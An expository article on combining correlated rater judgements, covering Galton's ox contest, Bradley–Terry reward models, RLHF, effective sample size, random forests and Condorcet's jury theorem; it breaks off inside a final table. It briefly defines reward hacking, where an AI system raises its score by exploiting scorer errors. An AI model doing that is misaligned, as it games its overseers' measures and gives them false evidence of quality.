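# Combining the judgements of many raters when their errors are correlated

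## What is combined, and what can go wrong

The usual way to combine several people's judgements of the same thing is to average their ratings or count their votes. Suppose five people score the helpfulness of an AI system's answer from 0 to 4, giving it 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3. The developer records the average, 3, and trusts it more than any single score. One rater was tired and another was in a generous mood, but errors from accidents like these tend to cancel because they push scores in different directions. This reasoning fails to the extent that the raters make the same mistakes.

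AI developers collect such ratings in bulk. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset for training AI systems, about 1,000 annotators in the United States scored responses on a five-point scale. *HelpSteer2* kept only responses whose helpfulness scores lay within 2 points of each other, which removed about 10% of the samples. *Poolwise* (2026) later checked one annotator's helpfulness score against the others' and put the reliability of a single score at 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. For coherence, it was only 0.26. A single score is therefore not very reliable, and averaging several should give a steadier result. But annotators can agree and still be wrong. If they all liked a fluent answer that contained a false claim, their scores would be close and the answer would pass the filter.

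### Galton's ox

The standard example of errors that cancel comes from a cattle show at Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out thirteen that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. He reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb.

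Both figures contain mistakes. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb. The mean guess was 1,197 lb, exactly the ox's weight. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb and a quarter of them at or below 1,162 lb.

This fits the idea of cancelling errors well. If 787 people err independently, with no shared bias and a typical error of 62 lb, their mean should fall within a few pounds of the truth (62 divided by the square root of 787 is 2.2). A close match was to be expected, though the exact match was luck. A shared error of even 20 lb would have been noticeable.

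Several features of the contest favoured the crowd. The judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory", the fee put off jokers, and the prize gave everyone a reason to be accurate. A correspondent named Perry-Coste suggested another in a letter that *Nature* printed just above Galton's reply in *Ballot Box* (1907). He suspected that most competitors were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, many of whom entered often, compared notes afterwards and corrected their next estimates. Galton thought that many were amateurs but admitted that he had no facts to test this. If Perry-Coste was right, the crowd had years of practice checking estimates against measured weights, which would reduce a shared bias.

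The ox example is also a single case, and people tend to claim more for such results than the data support. Part of a crowd's success follows from algebra. The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance (spread) of their guesses. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) calls this the diversity prediction theorem. Because variance is never negative, the squared error of the average can never exceed the individuals' average squared error. Suppose three people guess 10, 12 and 14 when the truth is 6. Their average, 12, is twice the true value, yet its squared error of 36 is still below the individuals' average of 38.7.

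Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found this pattern in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, where they re-analysed a sports-betting experiment whose experimenters had deliberately made the participants more biased. The crowd was not especially accurate but still beat an individual picked from it. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) goes further, arguing that cancellation does not generally explain crowd accuracy, because lopsided sets of guesses were not associated with larger collective errors. The ox example therefore illustrates well how errors cancel but is weak evidence that they usually do.

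### Three parts of an error

It helps to split a rater's error on an item into three parts:

*error = bias + shared error + idiosyncratic error*

Bias leans the same way on every item, or on every item with some feature. Raters who score long answers a point too high have a bias towards length. Shared error belongs to a particular item and to all or many of the people who rate it: an answer cites a court case that does not exist, nobody looks it up, and everyone scores that answer too high. Idiosyncratic error is the part that no other rater shares, such as a misread question or a slip of the mouse. (One rater's private leniency will also wash out if other raters are strict. What survives in an average is the lean of the pool as a whole.)

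Suppose an answer deserves 5 on a ten-point scale. The pool has a bias of +1, and the shared error on this answer is +2. Four raters add idiosyncratic errors of +2, −1, 0 and −1, so they write down 10, 7, 8 and 7. The average is 8, because the idiosyncratic errors cancel but the bias and the shared error still add 3 points. With four hundred raters from the same pool, the average would still be about 8.

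*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) divides the errors of AI judges in much the same way and shows that adding judges reduces only the judge-specific part. A standard variance formula gives the size of the reduction. Shared information is one common source of the remaining error, and *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) points out that the error from this source does not shrink as the crowd grows.

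Averaging over many items is a different operation, and it can remove shared errors too, if they follow no pattern. Here is the same pool on four answers, with enough raters that idiosyncratic error has vanished:

| Answer | True quality | Bias | Shared error | Pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +2 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | +1 | −1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | −1 | 7 |
| Mean | 5.5 | +1 | 0 | 6.5 |

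The shared errors sum to zero over the four answers, so the overall mean is too high by exactly the bias. Adding raters or items will not remove this bias. With enough items, patternless shared errors do little harm to an estimate of the system's overall quality, but they can still put the wrong answer on top. Here the pool ranks answer 1 first, although it is really third. A constant bias does not affect the ranking because it raises every answer's score equally, but a bias towards length can, because it raises only the scores of long answers.

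Nobody can determine the judges' shared error from their ratings alone. The proof in Afrin and Shihab subtracts some amount from an answer's true quality and adds it to every judge's error, which leaves the scores unchanged. A pooled 8 could be a true 8 with no error or a true 5 with 3 points of shared error. Disagreement among judges doesn't help, because it reflects only what they do not share. Finding the shared error requires something from outside the panel, such as a reference label (an answer that the checker treats as correct). If the reference is noisy, its mistakes look exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

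### From preference labels to a trained system

In *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, people scored each response on its own. More often, developers show a rater two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and record the choice as a preference label. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this might have changed. The label records a preference for the Ramaphosa answer.

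Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))*

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that A wins 73% of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training works backwards from labels to scores, so if 73 of 100 labels favour A, the best-fitting difference is about 1. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and training adjusts it to make the labels as a whole as probable as possible. It can then score responses that no person has seen.

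When only one person judges each pair, this fitting combines the judgements, without any averaging beforehand. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair first. The vote turns a split of 73 to 27 into a plain win for A.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a bias cancels out if it raises all responses equally, but not if it favours a feature such as length. If raters choose the longer of two equally good responses 73% of the time, the reward model is trained to score the longer one a point higher.

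Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(β × score), up to a common factor, where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one by a point. After training, the overrated response is 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and 148 times as likely if β is 5.

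In best-of-K selection, the system draws K responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without further training. If the four answers in the table are responses to one prompt, selecting on the pooled score keeps answer 1, worth 5, over answer 4, worth 7, because of answer 1's shared error. Patternless errors do little harm in an average over items, but they become dangerous in selection, which favours responses that the scorer overrates. A larger K provides more of these responses to choose from. Under their assumptions about the errors, Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overstatement that grows with the square root of the logarithm of K. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the scorer instead of giving better responses.

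### Finding an answer and settling a disagreement

If 73% of raters prefer A, it may be that A is better and the other 27% made a mistake, or that people want different things and nobody made a mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula fits both explanations equally well. Halpern and colleagues say that standard methods implicitly assume the first, treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a single truth. That assumption is reasonable for a question about who holds an office, but much less so for a question about how blunt an answer should be.

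Galton used the median both to estimate a fact and to settle a group decision. The weight of an ox can be measured, so the median guess can be checked against it. But in his letter he also recommended the median to juries fixing damages and councils voting grants, and the right grant cannot be measured. He argued that a majority of the voters condemn every other figure as too high or too low. That gives a group a reason to settle on the median, but it has no bearing on whether the sum is correct.

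*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the correct label is the one the designers would have chosen. They may provide evidence about a plain fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature, so that their decision counts because of who they are. A poll of community opinion estimates a fact about what the population thinks, and an unrepresentative pool will get that fact wrong, even though individual respondents are not mistaken when they differ. The raters' role also determines which checks make sense. Agreement between raters is a sensible test of quality when they are all judging the same fact, but a poor one when they represent a divided public.

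*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that voting theory is the right tool for such divisions, and for real conflicts of value that seems correct. Using it means giving up the parts of the error model that have no meaning without a correct answer: error correlation, competence (a rater's chance of voting for the correct option) and the effective number of raters. Condorcet's theorem on the reliability of majorities also needs a correct answer, as does any test of a panel against reference labels or any claim that training made responses better. Arguments about how to weigh conflicting wants don't need one, and neither do results on whether a voter can gain by misreporting, which require only that the voter prefers some outcomes to others.

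### Correlation, bias and manipulation

When raters' errors are correlated, each extra rater adds less information than an independent rater would. Choosing AI judges from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading AI judges from different companies on one standard test set, about the same as between judges from a single company's Gemini family.

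Bias distorts the combined judgement even when every rater is careful and works alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most labellers do this, the reward model learns to score confident answers higher, and more labels of the same kind only strengthen that tendency.

Manipulation means misreporting on purpose, and it depends on the combining rule as much as on the raters. Suppose nine ratings average 5 and a tenth rater honestly thinks 6. An honest report moves the average to 5.1. A report of 10 moves it to 5.5, closer to what the tenth rater wants. Galton complained that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness (quoted in the chapter *Statistical Investigations* of Karl Pearson's biography of him). Cranks may be sincere, but anyone who knows the rule can report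 an extreme value on purpose. The prize at the cattle show gave competitors a reason to be honest, since a false guess hurt only their own chances of winning. A rater who cares about what an AI system will tell other people has no such reason.

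## Theory: averaging ratings with correlated errors

Averaging ratings does not reduce the error that raters share. A short calculation gives the precision that extra raters can still add, which is usually much less than people expect.

### The variance of an average

Let n raters score the same item, and leave bias aside for now. Each rater's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ, which makes their covariance ρσ². The variance of a sum is the total of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. With n raters there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

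*variance of the sum = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²*

Dividing the sum by n gives the average, and divides the variance by n²:

*variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*

The term (1 − ρ)/n comes from idiosyncratic error and shrinks as n grows, while the term ρ comes from shared error and is the same for any n. If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/n, the rule behind the estimate for Galton's crowd. If ρ is 1, every rating is effectively a copy of the first, so the variance is σ² for any number of raters.

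The effective number of raters is the number m of independent raters whose average would be equally precise. Their average has variance σ²/m, and setting that equal to the expression above gives

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

With ρ = 0.3, 10 raters count as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent raters, and 100 raters count as 100/30.7, or 3.3. As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, here 3.33. The fifth rater adds 0.17 of an independent rater and the tenth adds 0.06. A panel of 21 raters counts as 3, which is 90% of the ceiling.

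| Error correlation | 3 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.11 |

Averaging still reduces variance when the correlation is positive but below 1. With ρ = 0.3, averaging ten ratings removes 63% of a single rating's variance, and adding another ninety removes only 6 percentage points more. At the correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports for leading AI judges from different companies, averaging any number of judges reduces variance no more than averaging 2.4 independent ones would.

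### Adding a bias

Bias enters the squared error separately:

*expected squared error = bias² + variance of the average*

In this example, every rater has an error variance of 1 and the pool has a bias of 0.5. The bias adds 0.25 to the squared error regardless of the number of raters.

| Raters | Squared error, ρ = 0 | Squared error, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
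| 100 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With ten such raters, the squared error is 0.62. Even an unlimited number of raters would only lower it to 0.55, whereas clearer instructions that halved the bias would lower it to 0.43 with the same ten.

The correlation between raters' errors does not reveal a constant bias, because computing it subtracts each rater's mean error. If every rater scores answers two points too high on average, their errors can still have a correlation of zero. A shared bias towards a feature does raise the correlation if that feature varies across the test items. For example, if all raters overrate long answers, and the items include long and short ones, their errors rise and fall together.

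### The same formula in surveys and decision analysis

Survey statisticians face the same problem. Interviewers save on travel by questioning several households in one village, but neighbours resemble each other, so twenty households in one village provide less information than twenty scattered ones. According to a survey handbook from the UN Statistics Division, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the ratio of the variance of an estimate from such a design to its variance under simple random sampling. Lynn and Gabler give Kish's expression for the effect of clustering as 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. The same expression is the denominator in the formula for the effective number of raters. If households in a village correlate at 0.05, twenty of them have a design effect of 1.95 and provide about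 as much information as ten scattered households.

The derivation in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, 1975) starts from the variance of a sum, as above, and defines ρ as the average correlation among the variables, so pairs of raters need not all be equally correlated. If the raters are equally noisy, the variance of the plain average depends on the pairwise correlations only through their mean. Kish first proposed his formula on intuition. In *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (1999), Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri used a statistical model to derive a version that covers both weighting and clustering, and found that it gives a conservative value for the actual design effect.

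According to the UN handbook, the design effect differs from one estimate to another within the same survey. Likewise, a panel of raters has no single effective size. If the raters' errors correlate at 0.1 on grammar and at 0.5 on factual accuracy, ten raters count as 5.3 independent raters for grammar and 1.8 for accuracy.

Adding raters from a different pool helps more than adding raters from the same pool who work under the same instructions, just as a survey gains more from visiting new villages than from interviewing more households in the same one. If ten raters' errors correlate at 0.3, adding ten more from the same pool raises the effective number of raters from 2.7 to 3.0. Adding ten from a different pool, equally noisy and correlated at 0.3 among themselves but at only 0.1 with the original ten, raises it to 4.3. The extra gain comes entirely from the lower correlation between pools,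 which a developer has to measure.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose estimation errors follow a joint distribution, mainly the multivariate normal (bell curves linked by correlations). They calculated how many independent sources would leave a decision maker with the same uncertainty as the correlated ones. For equally noisy and equally correlated sources, this is the effective number above. They described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low".

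They also looked at the value of information, meaning how much it improves a decision. The value of each further source can fall quickly, and even an endless supply of sources can be worth much less than knowing the answer. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) similarly concludes that an additional correlated expert usually contributes very little.

### Why raters make the same mistakes

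The formula takes ρ as given. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, tried to explain where it comes from. They quote earlier writers who listed the likely causes: experts see the same data, have similar training, use similar methods and discuss their views with each other. Their own model reduces this to cues and weights. A cue is any piece of evidence that a judge uses, such as a medical test result or, for someone rating an AI system's answer, its length or the presence of citations. Each judge's opinion is a weighted average of the cues plus random noise:

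*opinion = weight 1 × cue 1 + weight 2 × cue 2 + … + noise*

All judges see all the cues. Their opinions correlate more strongly when the cues correlate with each other, when there are more cues, and when the judges weight them alike. Their opinions correlate less when they concentrate on a few cues or are noisy. Two judges who take a plain average of the cues form the same opinion apart from noise. If each judge's noise has a ninth of the variance of that average, their opinions correlate at 0.9, even if the cues are uncorrelated.

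The correlation between cues was the most important factor over most of the range that Broomell and Budescu examined. In one simulation, they created four groups of 1,000 experts, each group with its own pattern of weighting eight moderately correlated cues. The experts agreed on which four cues were the most important but not on their order. Although the similarity of their weights varied a good deal, the correlation between their opinions changed little. For a developer, this suggests that asking raters to weigh the same evidence differently will add little independence. Giving them different evidence, say by having some raters check the sources and others test the code, should add more.

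They also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who estimated the value of unnamed players from four or five statistics. The predicted average correlations in the four groups were 0.72, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.60, and the observed ones were 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.61. The fit is good for a small test, but everyone worked from a fixed sheet of numbers, as the model assumes. The correlations would be harder to predict if raters could look things up for themselves.

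These are correlations between opinions, but the variance formula needs correlations between errors, which can be very different. If the true quality of items has a standard deviation of 3, and raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, their opinions correlate at 0.9 because they all track the truth. Putting 0.9 into the formula would make ten raters count as 1.1 independent raters, although their errors are independent and they should count as ten. Broomell and Budescu cite high correlations from earlier research, including 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. They take these as a sign that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. The figures alone cannot establish that, since good experts would also agree with each other.

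In the baseball data, the experts' opinions correlated at about 0.75 on average across all pairs, and each expert's opinions correlated at about 0.66 with the players' actual value. Holding actual value fixed, the partial correlation between two experts is roughly (0.75 − 0.66²) / (1 − 0.66²), or about 0.56. So a good part of the experts' agreement came from tracking actual value, but a substantial part did not. If 0.56 is close to the error correlation, a large panel of these experts would be worth fewer than two independent experts.

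Instructions and item difficulty do not appear in the model, but both can produce shared errors. A guideline that tells every rater to reward thoroughness makes their weights more similar, and if it leads them to reward padding, they will all do so on the same answers. A hard item creates shared error if it misleads everyone in the same direction, as a plausible but invalid proof can. If a hard item makes everyone guess, the raters' errors are all large on that item, but some guess high and others low, so averaging still cancels them.

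### What disagreement can reveal

Since idiosyncratic errors cancel and shared ones do not, it is tempting to look for raters who disagree. The identity introduced earlier as the diversity prediction theorem seems to encourage this. Machine-learning researchers know it as the ambiguity decomposition, after Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, who applied it to ensembles, groups of trained models whose outputs are combined. "Ambiguity" is their name for the spread of the members' outputs around the group's average:

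*group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread*

To prove the identity, we write each rater's error as the rating's difference from the group's average plus that average's difference from the truth. When we square this sum and average over raters, the cross term vanishes because differences from an average sum to zero. The remaining terms give the identity.

If three raters give 4, 6 and 8 when the truth is 7, their average is 6, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, with an average of 3.67. The squared distances from the group's average are 4, 0 and 4, with an average of 2.67. The group's squared error is the difference between these two averages, 3.67 − 2.67 = 1.

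The formula subtracts the spread, but moving a rating changes both terms, so extra spread helps only if the average individual error grows by less. If the ratings change to 2, 6 and 10, the spread rises from 2.67 to 10.67, the average individual error rises from 3.67 to 11.67, and the group's squared error is still 1. Three ratings of 6 would also give a squared error of 1, with no spread. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" but added the condition that individual errors must not increase.

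Their own experiment shows how hard that condition is to meet. They trained five neural networks to reproduce a simple square wave from 200 examples, and held back different examples from each network so that the five would differ. The group's error was no lower when they held back 40 examples per network than when they held back none. They reported that in other set-ups the relation between the number held back and the error could take almost any form.

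Disagreement is useful in practice because anyone can measure it without knowing the truth. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose training examples for a group of networks. From 800 random inputs, they picked the one on which the networks disagreed most, added it to the training set with its correct answer, and repeated the process. The networks learned better this way than from randomly chosen examples. Ratings that are far apart cannot all be close to the truth, so high disagreement means that the individual errors are large on average. But raters who agree may all be making the same error, so a team that sends only disputed answers to an expert will miss the errors that everyone shares.

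The spread also makes the average look more precise than it is. For ten raters with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, the expected spread is 0.63, with or without a bias. An analyst who knows only the ratings would normally estimate the standard error by dividing their standard deviation by the square root of the number of raters, which here gives about 0.26. The typical error of the average is 0.61, or 0.79 with the earlier bias of 0.5. With a hundred raters, the estimated standard error drops to 0.08, while the typical error, including the bias, is still 0.75.

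### Random forests

Computer scientists can build raters and adjust how much they resemble each other, which is difficult with people. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) built ensembles of decision trees, simple programs that classify a case by applying a series of tests to its features. He trained each tree on a random resample of the data and made only a few randomly chosen features available at each test. The ensemble's answer was the most common classification among the trees.

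Breiman proved a limit on such a forest's error rate in terms of two quantities. The strength s is the share of trees voting for the right answer minus the share voting for the most popular wrong one, averaged over cases. The correlation ρ is, when there are only two possible answers, the average correlation between two trees in whether they get a case right. The limit for a large forest is

*error rate ≤ ρ (1 − s²) / s²*

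The forest is wrong only when the margin between right and wrong votes falls below zero, which is at least s below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance of the margin divided by s². That variance is at most ρ(1 − s²), because correlated trees tend to be wrong on the same cases.

Breiman called the bound "likely to be loose". For example, if trees choosing between two answers are right 90% of the time, s is 0.8. With ρ = 0.3 the bound is then 17%, which is higher than the 10% error rate of a single tree. The bound is useful for relating correlation and strength, but not for predicting how well a forest will do. Halving the correlation halves the bound, and a large enough gain in strength does the same.

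Breiman also gives a bound for forests that average numbers instead of voting. The squared error of a large forest is at most ρ times the average squared error of a tree, where ρ is now the correlation between the trees' errors. This bound is tighter than the one for voting, and it matches the limit of the variance formula. The proof assumes that the trees' predictions are correct on average, so it too leaves out bias.

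His experiments show strength and correlation pulling against each other. On a set of 208 sonar readings with 60 features, he varied the number of features that a tree could consider at each question from 1 to 50, growing 400,000 trees in all. Beyond about four features the trees stopped getting stronger but kept getting more alike, and the forest's error slowly rose. On artificial data with ten classes and a thousand weak features, the opposite happened:

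| Features considered at each question | Average tree error | Correlation | Strength | Forest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.012 | 0.069 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.045 | 0.22 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.065 | 0.28 | 2.8% |

Trees that were wrong four times out of five produced a forest that was wrong about one time in nine, because the correlation between them was close to zero. But of the three forests, the one with the highest correlation was the most accurate because its trees were stronger, so selecting for low correlation alone would have led to the least accurate forest.

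### Where the formula misleads

A panel's effective number of raters can rise when its members get worse. Suppose ten raters have a shared error variance of 0.3 and an idiosyncratic variance of 0.7, so that ρ is 0.3 and they count as 2.7 independent raters. If they become careless and their idiosyncratic variance rises to 2.7, ρ falls to 0.1 and they count as 5.3, but the variance of their average rises from 0.37 to 0.57. The effective number compares a panel with independent raters of the same quality as its own members, so it is not a valid way to rank panels that differ in the quality of their members. Broomell and Budescu make the related point that nobody sensible would seek out unreliable experts merely because their opinions are less correlated.

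The formula also assumes that all raters in a panel are equally noisy. Suppose one rater has an error variance of 1, two others have a variance of 4, and all their errors are correlated at 0.3. The plain average of the three has a variance of 1.53, so the best rater alone would be more accurate. Unequal weights can fix this if it is known which raters are more accurate. The best choice of raters also depends on the size of the panel. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* studies forecasters of several types, where members of a type share more error with each other than with outsiders. It concludes that the most accurate type should form the majority of a small group, while the type with the least shared error should dominate a large one. Panels of a single type show a similar trade-off. Specialists with an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.4 are more accurate than generalists with a variance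 of 2 and a correlation of 0.1 on panels of up to five. The two types are equally accurate on panels of six, and generalists are more accurate on larger ones.

A single correlation can hide large differences between items. If errors are independent on half the items and correlated at 0.6 on the other half, the average ρ is 0.3. Ten raters are then equivalent to ten independent raters on the first half and 1.6 on the second. Using the average ρ gives 2.7, which yields the correct average squared error over all items but is wrong for both halves. A developer who relied on it would buy too many ratings for the first half and place too much trust in the scores for the second. The harm is greater if the scores are then used to select the highest-rated responses.

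Mistakes in the reference labels distort estimates of ρ because they look like errors the raters share. If raters are independent with an error variance of 1, and the reference has an unrelated error variance of 0.25, the measured correlation is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Any number of these raters would then seem to be worth at most five independent ones, when there is actually no such limit. The analyst's assumptions about ρ also matter. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, compared two ways of modelling correlation and found that they could lead to contradictory conclusions about whether more information was worth having.

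The ceiling of 1/ρ applies to averages of equally noisy, equally correlated ratings. Other ways of combining judgements can sometimes exceed it when raters hold different information. Suppose rain is as likely as not, and two forecasters have independent pieces of evidence that each justify a forecast of 70%. Someone with both pieces should say 84%, but the average of the forecasts is 70%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that, if forecasters use their information accurately, no combining rule that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast makes full use of that information in practice. Going outside that range requires knowing how much of the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If both had read the same weather report, each would still say 70%, but the right combined forecast would be 70% instead of 84%.

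## Theory: majority votes that are not independent

When raters pick one of two options instead of giving scores, the usual way to combine their judgements is a majority vote. Any shared error moves an average, but it changes the result of a large vote only if it makes most voters choose the wrong option.

### Condorcet's theorem

The standard result comes from a 1785 essay by the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet. A group with an odd number of members, so that it cannot tie, votes between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, with p above one half (competence), and that whether one voter is right does not affect the probability that another is (independence). Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to reach a correct majority than smaller ones, and the probability of a correct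 majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

With a competence of 0.6, the numbers are:

| Voters | Probability that the majority is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 |
| 11 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 0.83 |
| 51 | 0.93 |
| 101 | 0.98 |

A group of 1,001 such voters would be wrong less than once in a billion votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that even 100,000 voters with a competence of only 0.51 would reach a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

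The effect of adding two voters to a group shows why larger groups do better. The new voters change the result only if one side leads by a single vote and they both vote against it. The correct side is p/(1 − p) times as likely as the wrong side to hold such a lead. But the new voters overturn a correct lead with probability (1 − p)² and a wrong one with probability p², so overall they overturn a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as a correct one. At a competence of p = 0.6, this ratio is three to two. Going from three voters to five corrects 10.4% of decisions and makes 6.9% wrong, so accuracy rises from 64.8% to 68.3%.

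The conclusion about huge groups follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes approaches p, and since p is above one half, a correct majority becomes practically certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

Both arguments run in reverse if p is below one half. At a competence of 0.4, eleven voters are right only 25% of the time, and a huge group is almost always wrong. (The theorem also takes for granted that people vote for the option they believe to be correct, which is not always in their interest.)

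### Following a leader

Boland (1989) dropped independence by adding an opinion leader. The voters first form independent opinions, each correct with probability p, and so does the leader. Then each voter either copies the leader, with probability f, or sticks to their own opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, a later handbook chapter, report that a huge group is still almost never wrong if, and only if,

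*f < 1 − 1/(2p)*

The condition comes from the cases where the leader is wrong. A voter is then right only if they don't copy the leader and their own opinion is correct, which has probability (1 − f)p. This must exceed one half for the majority to overrule the leader, and rearranging gives the condition. At a competence of 0.6, the limit on f is about 0.17. If voters copy the leader 10% of the time, 54% of them still vote correctly when the leader is wrong, and a huge group gets the right answer. If they copy 20% of the time, only 48% do, so a huge group is wrong whenever the leader is, and its accuracy is the same as the leader's, 0.6.

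In this model, moderately large groups are more accurate than very large ones. With copying at 20%, eleven voters are right 72% of the time, because the correct side often wins a majority by chance even when the leader is wrong. Accuracy peaks at around 75% with about forty voters, then falls to 64% with a thousand and approaches 60% as the group keeps growing.

This would be hard to notice from the individual votes. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, because the leader is equally accurate. The correlation between two voters' errors is f², or only 0.04. According to the formula for the effective number of raters, a huge group with that error correlation is equivalent to 25 independent raters. A majority of 25 independent voters would be right 85% of the time, but the majority of this group is right only 60% of the time. The effective number describes the precision of an average, and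 can be a very poor guide to the accuracy of a majority vote.

A better leader raises the accuracy of a group that copies too much, but only to the leader's own level. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, found conditions under which leaders make a majority more reliable. This is plausible for small groups. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, so they would become more accurate by copying someone who is right 90% of the time. A thousand such voters would become less accurate by copying that person. People have good reason to follow a reliable leader, but *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that Condorcet's theorem can fail when the leader's opinions are reliable.

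### How much correlation a majority can bear

In 1992, Krishna Ladha tried to replace independence with a limit on correlation. According to Kaniovski's summary in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008), both of Condorcet's conclusions hold if the average correlation between votes is below a certain bound, but that bound gets lower as the group gets larger.

The variance formula for averages helps to explain why such a bound exists. If a correct vote counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the share of correct votes is an average, and its variance in a huge group is p(1 − p)ρ. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the probability of a wrong majority:

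*probability of a wrong majority ≤ p(1 − p)ρ / (p − ½)²*

At a competence of 0.6, the right-hand side is 24ρ. An average correlation of 0.001 therefore limits the error rate of a very large group to 2.4%, and a correlation of 0.01 limits it to 24%. Above a correlation of about 0.042, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The bound approaches zero only if the average correlation shrinks towards zero as voters join.

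In 1993 Ladha studied interchangeable votes, where swapping any two voters leaves all the probabilities the same. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, such votes behave as if chance first picked a level of competence for the question and everyone then voted independently at that level. Ladha found that a majority could still be more reliable than a single voter, but would not approach certainty.

His 1995 paper applied this to particular patterns of dependence. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) describes how Ladha and Sven Berg used urns to model opinions that spread from voter to voter. Suppose an urn holds three white balls for correct votes and two black ones for wrong votes. Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same colour. Before the voting starts, everyone has a 60% chance of being right, but each vote makes later voters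 more likely to vote the same way. The majority in a very large group is right 69% of the time, which is better than a single voter but far from certain.

These results make it tempting to look for a single level of correlation that a majority can tolerate. Kaniovski showed that no such level exists, because the correlation between pairs of voters does not determine how often the majority is right. His example has three voters, each with a competence of 0.75, and a correlation of 0.2 between every two of them. If they were independent, their majority would be right 84% of the time. With the correlation, it can be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time:

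| Correct votes | Least accurate majority | Most accurate majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 45% |
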